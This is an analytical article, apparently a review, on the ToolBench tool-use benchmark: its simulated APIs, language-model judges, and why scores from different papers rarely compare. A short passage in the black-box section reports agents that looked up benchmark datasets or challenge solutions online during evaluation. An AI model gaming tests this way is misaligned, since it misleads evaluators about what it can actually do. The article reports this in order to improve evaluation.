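They also found a bug in the code that ran ToolLLaMA. In September 2024 they raised its scores to 48.2% and 54.6%, although the project page lists the old ones. The correction changes the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar tools. With depth-first search, ToolLLaMA was between 8 and 19 points behind GPT-3.5 on every I1 and I2 set in the old scores. In the corrected scores, it is slightly ahead on I1-Inst. and both I2 sets, but 21.5 points behind on I1-Tool and 7.4 behind on I1-Cat. ToolLLaMA may therefore lose more on new tools than the old scores suggested. Puzzlingly,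 the loss is smaller on I1-Cat. than on I1-Tool, even though the tools in I1-Cat. should be the least familiar.

### Does the repair work?

Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the disabled tools after adding the virtual server. Even with half of the tools disabled, scores changed by no more than they normally vary between evaluations. This is partly by design, since the simulator takes over as soon as a tool is disabled. But the result also shows that models solved about as many tasks with simulated responses as with real ones.

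The choice of simulator affected scores a little. The group tried two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, each with a high and a low setting for randomness. Across these four set-ups, average scores varied by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model under test. That variation is small enough for comparing GPT-4 with ToolLLaMA, but too large for ranking two models 3 points apart.

They then measured how often the cache already held the response to a model's call. The table's "middle" cache is an earlier version with 91.6% of the final entries. Each cell gives the range of these rates across the two search methods, in percent.

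| | ToolBench's records only | Middle cache | Final cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 11.6–11.7 | 34.5–36.2 | 96.7–97.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 11.7 | 35.0–36.2 | 96.5–97.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 11.4–11.8 | 34.5–35.1 | 75.8–91.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.6–11.8 | 34.5–35.0 | 77.8–88.2 |

The middle column suggests that the cache works less well for newer models than Guo and colleagues conclude. The last 13,828 entries, about 8% of the cache, raised the hit rate for the older models from about 35% to 97%. The group last updated the cache on 12 February 2024 and measured the hit rates the next day. The new entries most likely came from earlier runs of the same models on the same tasks. If so, the high rates mostly show that a model tends to repeat its own calls. A model that nobody has yet run on StableToolBench may have a hit rate no higher than 35%, and the simulator or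 the real APIs would have to supply the remaining responses.

Lu and colleagues had a similar problem in 2025. Some calls failed because the cache did not contain them, even when they used the same API and parameters as in the StableToolBench experiments. The simulator should have answered these calls, so it was presumably not running. Lu and colleagues dropped every task they could not reproduce, which left 580 of 765. I3 shrank from 61 tasks to 17, too few for a useful score.

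Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could tell real API responses from simulated ones. They chose 70 working APIs and showed three annotators a real and a simulated response to the same call. The annotators judged which looked more like a real API response overall, and compared how well the two followed the documented format and fulfilled the request. They could not reliably tell the two apart. Ties were common, and when the annotators did choose, they more often picked the simulated response as the realistic one.

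Another evaluator checked a sample of 50 simulated responses against the documentation and judged 90% reasonable, 6% unreasonable and 4% uncertain. The simulator's output also changed with the request. When each of 60 simulated APIs received five different calls, only two APIs gave the same response twice.

These results show that the responses look right. Real APIs often return terse or badly formatted data, so a simulator whose responses seem more realistic than real ones is probably too tidy. The results also come from APIs that still worked, whereas the simulator is mainly needed to replace those that don't, and the cache may hold fewer real examples for them.

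### Training a simulator on real responses

For the 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues built a specialized simulator, MirrorAPI, by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 95,272 request-response pairs covering 7,437 APIs.

To collect the pairs, the group downloaded fresh documentation from RapidAPI and checked which APIs responded. A language model invented situations for using each API, then wrote requests to fit them. The group made 200 calls to each API and discarded most of the failures, but kept about 10,000 caused by faulty parameters so that MirrorAPI would learn to reject bad calls. GPT-4o then removed pairs that did not match the documentation and wrote additional ones based on real examples. The training data are therefore partly synthetic and match the documentation more closely than RapidAPI itself does, where the documentation is often wrong.

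For 44,440 of the pairs, OpenAI's o1-preview also wrote an explanation of how the API probably worked. Training MirrorAPI on these explanations as well improved its responses slightly, even when it responded without writing an explanation first.

The main test compared simulated responses with real ones using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Identical texts score 100. "Seen" APIs are those in the training data, and they are split into thirds by number of training examples.

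| BLEU | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 |
| Unseen APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 |
| Seen APIs, many examples | 10.0 | 12.1 | 74.2 |
| Seen APIs, some examples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Seen APIs, few examples | 14.8 | 15.9 | 86.3 |

MirrorAPI nearly copies the real response for APIs in its training data. On successful calls to other APIs, it still does better than models without this training, but most of its text differs from the real response. A second measure, which uses embeddings to compare the meaning of the two texts, shows a smaller advantage on these calls, with 69.9 for MirrorAPI and 63.1 for GPT-4o. MirrorAPI probably scores high on failed calls because error messages are repetitive.

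A simulator that names the wrong streaming service but gets the rest of a long response right loses very little of its BLEU score, because BLEU does not measure whether a response is true. BLEU also does not measure plausibility. GPT-4o rated how well each response fit the documentation and the request, on a scale up to 10. On successful calls to unseen APIs, o1-preview scored 7.67 and MirrorAPI scored 6.86, even though MirrorAPI's responses were closer to the real ones.

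For a benchmark, it matters more whether models get the same scores in a simulated environment as in the real one. To test this, Guo and colleagues needed tasks for which all the APIs still worked. They had GPT-4o write requests, each based on two to five randomly chosen APIs, then removed those that were unsolvable or led to a broken tool, which left 158. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA attempted these tasks with the real APIs and with two simulators, MirrorAPI and GPT-4o.

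The scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs for all three models and both search methods. With GPT-4o as the simulator, they were much lower. This casts doubt on the 2024 server, which also used a prompted general-purpose model. However, that server was not the same as the GPT-4o simulator, and it had a large cache of real examples. Similar average scores with MirrorAPI and the real APIs also don't show that a model solved the same tasks in both environments.

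After general training, MirrorAPI had a BLEU score of only 27.1 on a sample of calls from StableToolBench's cache. The group trained it further on 110,700 cached calls, and the new version, MirrorAPI-Cache, reached 84.9. The group describes these calls as real data, but the 2024 server also saved simulated responses in the cache. Unless the group removed those, MirrorAPI-Cache's training data included responses that GPT-4 Turbo made up.

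Scores on the 765 tasks were much lower with MirrorAPI-Cache as the environment and GPT-4o as the judge than in 2024. The scores are averages recalculated from the six test sets, because some of the published averages don't match the individual results.

| SoPR (%) | Chain of thought | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 32.3 |

Much of the drop probably comes from the judge. The released answers of GPT-4 with depth-first search had a pass rate of 71.1% in 2023, but averaged only about 19% when GPT-4o judged them. Guo and colleagues think GPT-4o is much stricter than GPT-3.5.

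Depth-first search now adds less than a point. Guo and colleagues suggest that going back and trying again helps less when few APIs fail. If they are right, part of DFSDT's large advantage in 2023 came from working around broken services, and a test without failures can't measure that skill. But the 2024 server also replaced broken services, and depth-first search still added more than 10 points for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the explanation is incomplete.

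### Does a response have to be true?

One objection to simulating APIs is that a model can pass by telling the user something false, for example if the simulator invents a streaming service for the Spider-Man film. Guo and colleagues answer that a simulator does not need to give the same response as the real API. For a question about today's weather, any reasonable temperature is acceptable.

For much of what ToolBench tests, this is a good answer. The model has to choose an API, fill in the parameters, read the response and report it. A model that can do this with an invented temperature can do it with a real one. A passed task then means that the model handled the call well, so SoPR doesn't estimate how often a model gives users true answers.

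Simulating APIs with GPT-4 Turbo works less well when one call depends on another. Suppose one API returns an ID number for a film and a second API looks up films by ID. When GPT-4 Turbo simulates the second response, its prompt contains the second call, the documentation and some examples, but not the first response, so it may invent a different film for the same ID. Each response is plausible by itself, but the two contradict each other, and a careful model that notices this could do worse than one that doesn't.

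Calls that change something, such as making a booking or deleting a file, are harder to simulate. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models as simulators on 400 calls from 167 artificial environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, the model received the tool's code and all the stored data, and had to predict the response and the changes to the data.

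When a call was not supposed to change the stored data, all seven models left it alone at least 97.5% of the time. They did much worse when a call required changes. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the data exactly right in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with more. Its visible response was still exactly right in 80%, 76.5% and 26% of these cases, respectively. The model under test would often receive a perfect confirmation of a booking that the simulator had recorded wrongly, and the error would appear only in a later call. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since the correct data can include details such as the current time, which a simulator may have no way to know. But the simulators in this test had far more information than those in StableToolBench, which are given neither a tool's code nor its stored data.

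This problem probably affects fewer ToolBench tasks than the results might suggest. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), readily accessible APIs are often simple tools that only read data. Looking up films or NBA news changes nothing, so the simulator has no changes to track. The problem is more serious for newer benchmarks with calendars, shops and bank accounts.

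### Simulators that check the call first

Several simulators from 2026 check for bad calls before responding. *ParaAgent* uses rules to check that the tool exists and that the required parameters are present and in the right form. A model trained on 241,949 real request-response pairs writes a response only after this check, with a cache to avoid repeated work. This avoids the worst fault of the 2024 simulator, which gave a useful answer to almost any call.

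Rules can't catch every mistake. A request for the weather in the wrong city, for example, can be well formed. *Gecko* (2026) also uses a language model to check whether the values make sense. With each of three models, it detected all the errors of form but only 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning. *Gecko* also keeps a running record of the state of the task, which the StableToolBench simulators lack.

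Other groups avoid the problem by replacing the simulator with ordinary code, which gives the same result every time and can store data properly. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* describes language-model simulators as prone to hallucination and inconsistent records, and presents a method for automatically turning real services into Python functions. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares this kind of code copy with 14 real tools from Lark, a workplace app. The researchers used 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures, and gave the copy the same starting data as the real tool. On two measures of text similarity, the copy's responses were about three times as close to the real ones as a baseline simulator's were. The baseline tended to return generic error messages, while the copy reproduced the service's specific error codes.

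Simulating APIs with a language model remains attractive because it is cheap. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a free model with 8 billion parameters to write the tasks, play the user, simulate the tools and judge the results. That may be good enough for training, where a model sees thousands of tasks and some noise is tolerable. But in a benchmark, one model's misunderstanding of an API could affect the task, the API's simulated response and the grade. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on how closely it resembles the real environment.

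Code that reproduces the behavior of ToolBench's dead APIs would be the most reliable replacement for them, but it would be hard to write. RapidAPI publishes documentation for its services but not the programs and databases behind them. Once an API has shut down, a copy can be checked only against whatever calls were recorded while it was running.

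## Can ToolBench scores from different papers be compared?

ToolBench scores from different papers usually cannot be compared, because the models may have attempted different tasks and different judges may have graded them. Scores within one paper are easier to compare, provided its researchers ran every system themselves.

### Four test sets under one name

The original test set has 1,100 tasks. StableToolBench keeps the 765 that a panel of language models judged solvable. Du and colleagues read the tasks themselves and kept 632. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps only 212.

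| | I1-Inst. | I1-Tool | I1-Cat. | I2-Inst. | I2-Cat. | I3-Inst. | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 1,100 |
| StableToolBench | 163 | 158 | 153 | 106 | 124 | 61 | 765 |
| Du and colleagues | 115 | 132 | 142 | 107 | 98 | 38 | 632 |
| Xiong and colleagues | | | | | | | 212 |

Comparing the counts column by column shows that Du's group must have rejected at least 134 of StableToolBench's 765 tasks and kept at least one task that StableToolBench lacks, so the smaller sets are not simply stricter versions of the larger ones.

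Xiong and colleagues wanted to use only real API responses, because the quality of simulated ones could affect a model's performance. They had GPT-4o write a call to each of the 3,225 tools in the test set, and dropped a tool if its response contained a message such as "404", "unauthorized" or "blocked". They did not count a failure against a tool if GPT-4o's call was faulty. About a third of the tools, 1,067, still worked. They kept a task only if all its tools worked, which left 212 of what they count as 1,200 tasks.

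This avoids simulation, but the resulting test hardly distinguishes between models. With complete documentation, GPT-4o completed 64.9% of the 212 tasks, GPT-4o mini 64.5% and the much older GPT-3.5 63.8%. The margin of error is about 6 points.

The choice of tasks can also favor one system over another. Du and colleagues ran three systems on both the original task set and their own, using the same scoring formula. The scores of ToolLLaMA and GPT-4 with ToolBench's retriever changed by less than 3 points. But the score of AnyTool, their own system, rose from 44.8% to 58.2%, which doubled its lead over GPT-4.

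The difference is greatest on I3. AnyTool solved 32 of the original 100 tasks and 24 of the 38 that remained, while GPT-4 solved 8 of the original tasks and 1 of the remaining ones. If these figures come from the same runs, the review removed a quarter of the tasks AnyTool had solved and seven of the eight GPT-4 had solved. The size of AnyTool's lead therefore depends heavily on which tasks Du's group kept, though nothing suggests that they chose tasks to suit AnyTool.

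### How much do other choices matter?

The table shows how much the same system's score can change when researchers vary one condition. The metric row uses Guo and colleagues' 2024 runs of GPT-3.5.

| Choice | Conditions compared | Scores (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIs supplied | GPT-4 with retrieved APIs or the oracle set | 31.8 or 38.9 | Du and colleagues |
| Search method | GPT-4 with one path or DFSDT | 29.6 or 38.9 | Du and colleagues |
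| Search method | GPT-5.2 on I2, with ReACT or DFSDT | 65.0 or 75.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Retries | AnyTool on I3, without or with further attempts | 15.8 or 63.2 | Du and colleagues |
| Documentation | GPT-4o with no descriptions or complete ones | 62.4 or 64.9 | Xiong and colleagues |
| Metric | GPT-3.5's solved answers or original pass rate | 9.8 or 50.7 | Guo and colleagues |
| Judge | ToolOmni with Gemini-3 or Qwen2.5-32B as judge | 32.0 or 79.2 | *ToolOmni* |

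The retries row is an extreme case because AnyTool also searches for more APIs before it tries again, so the gain comes from both the wider search and the extra attempts.

Supplying the oracle set does not always help. ToolOmni, a 4-billion-parameter model that searches for its own tools, averages 54.7% with the oracle set and 54.1% without it. Although these averages are close, having to search raises its score by 7.2 points on I2 and lowers it by 7.4 on I3. Irrelevant tools in the prompt can affect scores more. *ToolOmni* reports that ToolLLaMA's score on I3 fell from 39.3% to 20.5% when the prompt also included 15 tools that resembled the right ones.

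The effect of the call budget is unknown because none of these studies varied it. ToolOmni and the systems compared with it were limited to six tool-execution turns, while Du's group allowed ten calls. ChatGPT averaged 3.98 calls per task and ToolOmni 2.47, so a limit of six probably affects ChatGPT more often than ToolOmni.

Guo and colleagues' test of MirrorAPI is the only controlled comparison of real and simulated responses. The effect of simulation on scores depended on the simulator, so describing a test environment only as "simulated" is too vague.

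Changing the judge moved the score almost as much as AnyTool's retries did. *ToolOmni* gives scores from three judges, apparently for the same answers:

| SoPR (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini-3 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOmni | 54.1 | 32.0 | 79.2 |
| ChatGPT | 41.7 | 32.2 | 54.6 |
| ToolLLaMA, version 2 | 42.2 | 30.3 | 53.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, version 1 | 28.5 | 21.9 | 46.6 |
| ToolGen | 34.7 | 15.6 | 32.8 |

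ChatGPT is marginally ahead of ToolOmni when Gemini-3 is the judge. The older ToolLLaMA beats ToolGen under two of the three judges, but not under GPT-5. The researchers' conclusions that ToolOmni leads under every judge and that the ranking is stable are therefore not quite true.

Qwen2.5-32B is also a questionable judge because it had already checked the solution paths used to train ToolOmni, so ToolOmni may have learned to write answers that Qwen accepts. Replacing GPT-5 with Qwen as the judge raises ToolOmni's score by 25 points but ChatGPT's by only 13. Of the three judges, GPT-5 has the best evidence of reliability, since its labels agreed closely with those of three human annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The researchers report no such check for the other two.

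### Four papers from 2026

*ToolOmni* presents a model that finds tools and then uses them, as do Fang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a control program, ToolGate, which allows a call only if certain conditions hold and checks the response before the model may rely on it. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) train a model only to choose tools.

| | *ToolOmni* | Fang and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
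|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 765 | given as 641, probably 765 | 765 | number not stated |
| Environment | recorded responses, then MirrorAPI | StableToolBench | none, since the model makes no API calls | not stated whether live or simulated |
| Judge | GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini | GPT-4o mini | none, uses an answer key | unnamed language models |
| Metric | SoPR and SoWR | SoPR and SoWR | F1 and exact match | pass rate and win rate |
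| Main result | 54.1% SoPR | 53.2%, 44.0% and 52.2% SoPR on I1-, I2- and I3-Inst. | F1 of 0.531 | pass rates of 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% on I1, I2 and I3, with GPT-5.2 |

(The figure of 641 equals 765 minus the 124 I2-Cat. tasks, but Fang and colleagues report results for I2-Cat. too.)

ToolOmni and Fang and colleagues' ToolWeaver look the most comparable, because both have to find their own tools and are scored with the same metric. ToolWeaver's three scores average 49.8%, apparently 4.3 points behind ToolOmni. That gap is much smaller than the difference between the two papers' scores for ToolGen, an earlier system that both include.

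| ToolGen's SoPR (%) | I1 | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published earlier | 56.1 | 52.2 | 47.5 |
| Rerun by Fang and colleagues | 53.0 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| In *ToolOmni* | 39.6 | 40.6 | 23.0 |

ToolGen's score on I3 falls by half between the first row and the last. In Fang and colleagues' rerun, the I1 score of one version of ToolLLaMA falls from 56.1% to 28.9%.

One rough way around this is to compare each model's lead over ToolGen. ToolOmni is 19.7 points ahead and ToolWeaver 5.0, which suggests that ToolOmni is the stronger system. But the size of the lead also depends on the judge. ToolOmni's lead is 16 points when Gemini-3 is the judge and 46 when Qwen is. To settle the question, someone would have to run both models with the same tools and have the same judge grade them.

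Dai and colleagues use StableToolBench's tasks, but their model only lists the tools it would use, without calling them. F1 combines the share of its chosen tools that are in the answer key with the share of the key's tools that it chose. A model could choose all the right tools and still fail every task by filling in the parameters badly, so an F1 of 0.531 is not comparable with a 53.1% SoPR.

Liu and colleagues report far higher pass rates than the other results, but they use ToolBench's original metric, which can give credit for impossible tasks. Since both filtered sets leave out many I3 tasks, a 91.8% pass rate on I3 probably does not mean the model completed 91.8% of the original tasks.

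Liu and colleagues may not have used the original task set either. All 72 pass rates in their main results look like multiples of a quarter of a percentage point, rounded to one decimal place. Grading 400 answers per group would produce this pattern, but the original groups have 600, 400 and 100 tasks, and StableToolBench's have 474, 230 and 61. Running 100 tasks four times would also produce it.

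These pass rates can't be meaningfully compared with those from 2023. With ReACT, GPT-4 passed 69.5% of the I2 tasks in Qin and colleagues' experiment, while GPT-5.2 passed 65.0% in Liu and colleagues'. GPT-5.2 is much more capable, so its lower score must come from the test conditions. Win rates aren't comparable either, because the reference model is now Qwen3-235B instead of ChatGPT.

Comparisons within Liu and colleagues' results are sounder because every system had the same instructions, tool descriptions and limits. DFSDT raised GPT-5.2's pass rate by 6.5 points on I1, 10.3 on I2 and 5.5 on I3, so it is reasonable to conclude that the method still helps a recent model.

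None of the four papers reports a score for a frontier model that is current in December 2026. The newest models tested on whole tasks are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Dai and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only on choosing tools. GPT-5.5 had the higher F1, 0.569, and matched the answer key exactly on 33.6% of tasks. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had the most exact matches, at 38.8%.

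Frontier models could get these low scores even when they choose useful APIs, because the answer key presumably comes from ChatGPT's 2023 lists of relevant APIs, which can leave out equally useful ones. Dai and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model comes close to GPT-5.5 after training on ToolBench data, perhaps partly because it learned which of several similar APIs ChatGPT tended to list.

### What do researchers use ToolBench for now?

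Much of the recent work uses ToolBench for its catalogue. Few public collections have so many documented APIs, so it is useful for testing search methods even if many of the APIs no longer work. But retrieval scores also depend on the set-up. Fang and colleagues measured an NDCG@1 of 28.0 for ToolBench's own retriever on I3, which rose to 70.0 when it searched only the APIs relevant to that group. In *ToolOmni*, the same retriever scores 77.5 with the full catalogue of just over 16,000 APIs and 79.8 with the smaller pool. *ToolOmni* also uses more test requests, 218 for I3, so catalogue size may not be the only reason the two papers' scores differ.

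A larger catalogue can also help a complete system, because it is more likely to contain an API that works. When Du and colleagues limited AnyTool to 1,000 randomly chosen APIs, it solved 7.9% of their I3 tasks. It solved 36.8% with 10,000 APIs and 63.2% with the full catalogue.

ToolBench is also a common source of training data. Fang and colleagues trained ToolWeaver on 489,702 pairs of requests and tools, then on 183,336 solution paths. Dai and colleagues were more selective, removing requests that were not in English or that revealed an API's name, and trained on 14,418 examples.

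Their model's training also helped outside ToolBench, on a simulated set of everyday apps called AppWorld. In this test, their model chose the tools and GPT-5 mini wrote the code to use them. The share of completed tasks rose from 13.3% to 33.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model and from 15.2% to 37.2% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Dai and colleagues think the gains would have been larger if ToolBench had more tasks in which one call depends on another. They describe most of its tool combinations as parallel.

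Other researchers build new tests from ToolBench's parts. Du and colleagues wrote AnyToolBench, 400 tasks without an oracle set, so a system must search the whole catalogue. Xiong and colleagues tested whether models recover from mistakes. They cut correct solution paths short, added a faulty call and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-72B's completion rate fell by 0.2 points when the faulty call had no parameters, but by 13.0 when it had a wrong value. A call with a wrong value can still return a normal-looking response, and the researchers found that models tended to accept it. GPT-4o's rate fell by 2.2 and 2.4 points in the same two conditions.

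### What does a paper need to state?

A reader can interpret a ToolBench score only if the paper states:

- which tasks the model attempted, and how the average weights each group
- which APIs the model received, or how many it had to search
- how many paths or attempts it could make, and the limit on calls
- whether the API responses were live, recorded or simulated, and which simulator produced them
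- the exact version of the judge
- how the metric treats unsolvable tasks and answers the judge is unsure about
- whether the researchers ran the other systems themselves or copied their scores

*ToolOmni* meets most of these requirements. Its 54.13% comes from StableToolBench's solvable tasks and is the unweighted average of the I1, I2 and I3 scores, so the 61 I3 tasks count for a third of the result. The model searched more than 16,000 APIs and had up to six turns to use them. Its API calls returned a recorded response where one existed and a MirrorAPI simulation otherwise.

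It is less clear which model was the judge, because the main text lists GPT-5 and the appendix lists GPT-5 Mini. The paper also defines SoPR only as the percentage of requests solved and does not explain how it counts answers that the judge labels unsure.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 has a more serious problem. The paper puts ToolOmni 11.78 points ahead, but GPT-3.5's scores of 51.43%, 41.19% and 34.43% exactly match those that Fang and colleagues quote from earlier work. The *ToolOmni* researchers probably copied them, in which case different judges graded the two systems. The lead may still be about right, because the paper's comparison of judges includes a separate ChatGPT score graded by GPT-5, which ToolOmni beats by 12.4 points. With Gemini-3 as the judge, ToolOmni has no lead.

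## What can be tested when a system's inner steps are hidden?

A *black-box system* is one whose inputs and outputs outsiders can see, but whose inner workings they can't. The term covers systems that differ a great deal in how much they hide. Three kinds matter for tool use:

- **Visible calls.** The provider keeps the weights and training data secret, but the model accepts the tester's tools and returns each call as text. The tester's own program then runs the call. ChatGPT and GPT-4 worked this way in 2023.
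- **Hidden reasoning.** The tester still supplies the tools and receives the calls, but the model also reasons in private before and between them.
- **Finished product.** The system chooses its own tools, runs them on the provider's servers and shows only an answer.

ToolBench was built for visible calls, and its method loses a little more with each further thing that a provider hides.

| What ToolBench relies on | Visible calls | Hidden reasoning | Finished product |
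|---|---|---|---|
| The tester supplies the API documentation | yes | yes | usually not |
| The tester controls the search loop | yes | partly | no |
| The judge can read the solution path | yes | calls and responses only | no |
| The tester knows the training data | no | no | no |

The APIs can also be black boxes, which makes the task harder for the model but doesn't stop a tester from watching what the model does. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) varies how much documentation GPT-5 receives, down to function names alone. In that hardest condition, a method that learns about tools by trying them out reached an execution accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.44 for an earlier method.

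### Closed models can take the test

Closed models can be run on ToolBench. Qin and colleagues tested four in 2023, and Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on ToolBench's tasks in 2026. The tester's program runs the tool calls and stores the whole conversation, so it can also carry out DFSDT. To abandon a path, the program cuts the conversation back to an earlier point and asks the model for a different action. The provider doesn't need to support the search or know about it.

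The results are harder to interpret, though. OpenAI let developers put API documentation in a special field of each request, but Qin and colleagues did not know how OpenAI formatted that field for ChatGPT. For ToolLLaMA, they pasted the documentation into the prompt. The two models may therefore have read the same documentation in different forms, which could explain some of the difference between their scores. The group also wrote that it was unclear how the best closed models had learned to use tools.

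### What hidden reasoning changes

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* says that models such as GPT-5.5 can think between tool calls, and that this thinking is not visible through the API. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), OpenAI, Gemini and Claude give users a summary instead. The summary is sometimes missing, as in an o3 response posted on OpenAI's developer forum under the title *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, where an empty summary is followed by a complete function call with its arguments.

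Most of what the model writes is hidden. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four OpenAI models and found between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every answer token. Testers can't always switch the reasoning off. OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that sets the reasoning effort to "none".

ToolEval can still score a model whose inner steps are hidden, because neither its pass rate nor its win rate requires the model's thoughts. The rules for a pass depend on the calls, the API responses, how the model finished and the final answer, all of which the tester still has. The win rate has a criterion named "reasoning", but it concerns how well the answer explains a failure.

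Hidden reasoning makes failures harder to diagnose. If a model calls Search By Title with the wrong country, the tester can see the mistake but not whether the model misread the request or the documentation. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to compare ReACT with DFSDT. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as considering multiple approaches before they respond, so a model may drop a bad plan before making any call. In that case, "ReACT" means only that the visible steps never backtrack, and a limit on calls does not limit the hidden search.

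### Finished products

Sun's group use the term *agentic LLM API* for services in which several language models plan, call tools and exchange messages out of the user's sight. They give three reasons for hiding these steps: the full record is long and messy, it could help competitors copy the system or attackers get around its safeguards, and hiding it lets the provider replace a model or tool without changing anything that users see. Such replacements make tests much harder to repeat.

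A tester could type ToolBench's instructions into a product that hides its inner steps. But the product might answer the Hailee Steinfeld request with its own search engine, without calling Search By Title, so the oracle set, the API retriever and the call budget would no longer apply. ToolEval's rules couldn't be fully applied either, because they pass a model that gives up after trying every API, and nobody outside the company would know which APIs the product had tried. The test would measure how well the product answers ToolBench's requests, which may be worth knowing but isn't comparable with a pass rate.

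Sun and colleagues tried to predict the length of a model's hidden reasoning from what outsiders can see, which is much easier than working out the steps themselves. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, so they could check the predictions. Small neural networks chose among 9 to 12 ranges of length and were right 22% to 44% of the time, depending on the dataset. That is better than guessing, but far from reconstructing which tools a system called.

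### Undisclosed training data

Outsiders don't know which of ToolBench's tools a commercial model was trained on, so they can't use ToolBench to test whether GPT-4 generalizes to unseen tools. If a closed model does equally well on I1-Inst. and I1-Tool, it may have learned to handle new tools, but it may also have trained on the tools in both sets, or on none of them. The comparison works only if the model trained on one group of tools and not the other, and a tester without the training data can't verify either condition.

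Evaluators can test a model on a tool invented after the model's release, since the tool's name and data cannot have been in the training set. However, everything needed to use the tool may still be familiar. For example, a new weather API that takes a city and a date closely resembles hundreds of old ones. Inventing a new category of tool is much harder. An invented tool also stays new only while it stays private, which is why Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, recommends held-out or refreshed tasks for leaderboards.

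Products with web access can also find a benchmark online while they are being tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which browsing agents opened benchmark datasets on Hugging Face and cybersecurity agents found the solutions to their challenges in blog posts. ToolBench's instructions are public, as are solution paths from several models. A product could therefore find a worked solution to the request it had just received, and a tester who saw only its answer would probably not notice.

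### Models that change without notice

Repeating a test is informative only if the model has not changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the group looked for lasting shifts in the average.

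Researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers could not confirm the changes. Of the providers they asked, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, a test repeated after three months has about a one-in-five chance of reaching an altered model, although the rate differed widely between providers. A detected change may not matter, since a new software version might shift the output probabilities without affecting tool use. But after a change, testers can't be sure that a lower score has some other cause. The same is true if ToolEval's judge changes, since it is also a closed model behind an API.

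Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can change how often each appears. To find these prompts, the tester sends random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keeps those that produce different first tokens. Sending the same prompts again later shows whether the balance between the tokens has changed. A tester could do this before and after a ToolBench run at little cost. For open-weight models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers another test, which compares the provider's responses with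 those of a genuine copy that the tester runs locally.

Some faults affect only some of the requests in a run. Chauvin and Lalanne describe how infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Tests with many calls are especially likely to encounter such faults. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being affected, about half of tasks that needed four requests would include at least one degraded response.

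### Grading the answer alone

A tester can at least grade what a finished product gives the user. Guo and colleagues introduced such a score in 2025, *Final Answer Completeness* (FAC), to use alongside SoPR. They argue that users need the answer, and that how the model reached it matters less. The grader reads only the request and the final answer, and labels the request solved or unsolved.

To build the grader, they drew 3,714 samples from ToolBench's training data and had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo label them. Two people then labeled 77 of the samples. Finally, they trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to do the grading. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of an open model, which is an advantage over a commercial judge.

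The trained grader agreed with each of the two people on 68 of the 77 samples (88.3%). The people agreed with each other on 92.2%, so the grader comes fairly close to human agreement, but the margin of error is about 7 points. The paper doesn't mention removing the 77 samples from the training data, and if they stayed in, the grader's agreement rates may be somewhat inflated.

These figures measure whether an answer is complete, not whether it is true. In the labeling prompt, the models are instructed to "assume that the information provided is accurate" unless it conflicts with common knowledge, and not to be too harsh. Under the same prompt, an answer that reports finding nothing after reasonable attempts is acceptable, although a grader that reads only the answer can't check whether the system made any attempts.

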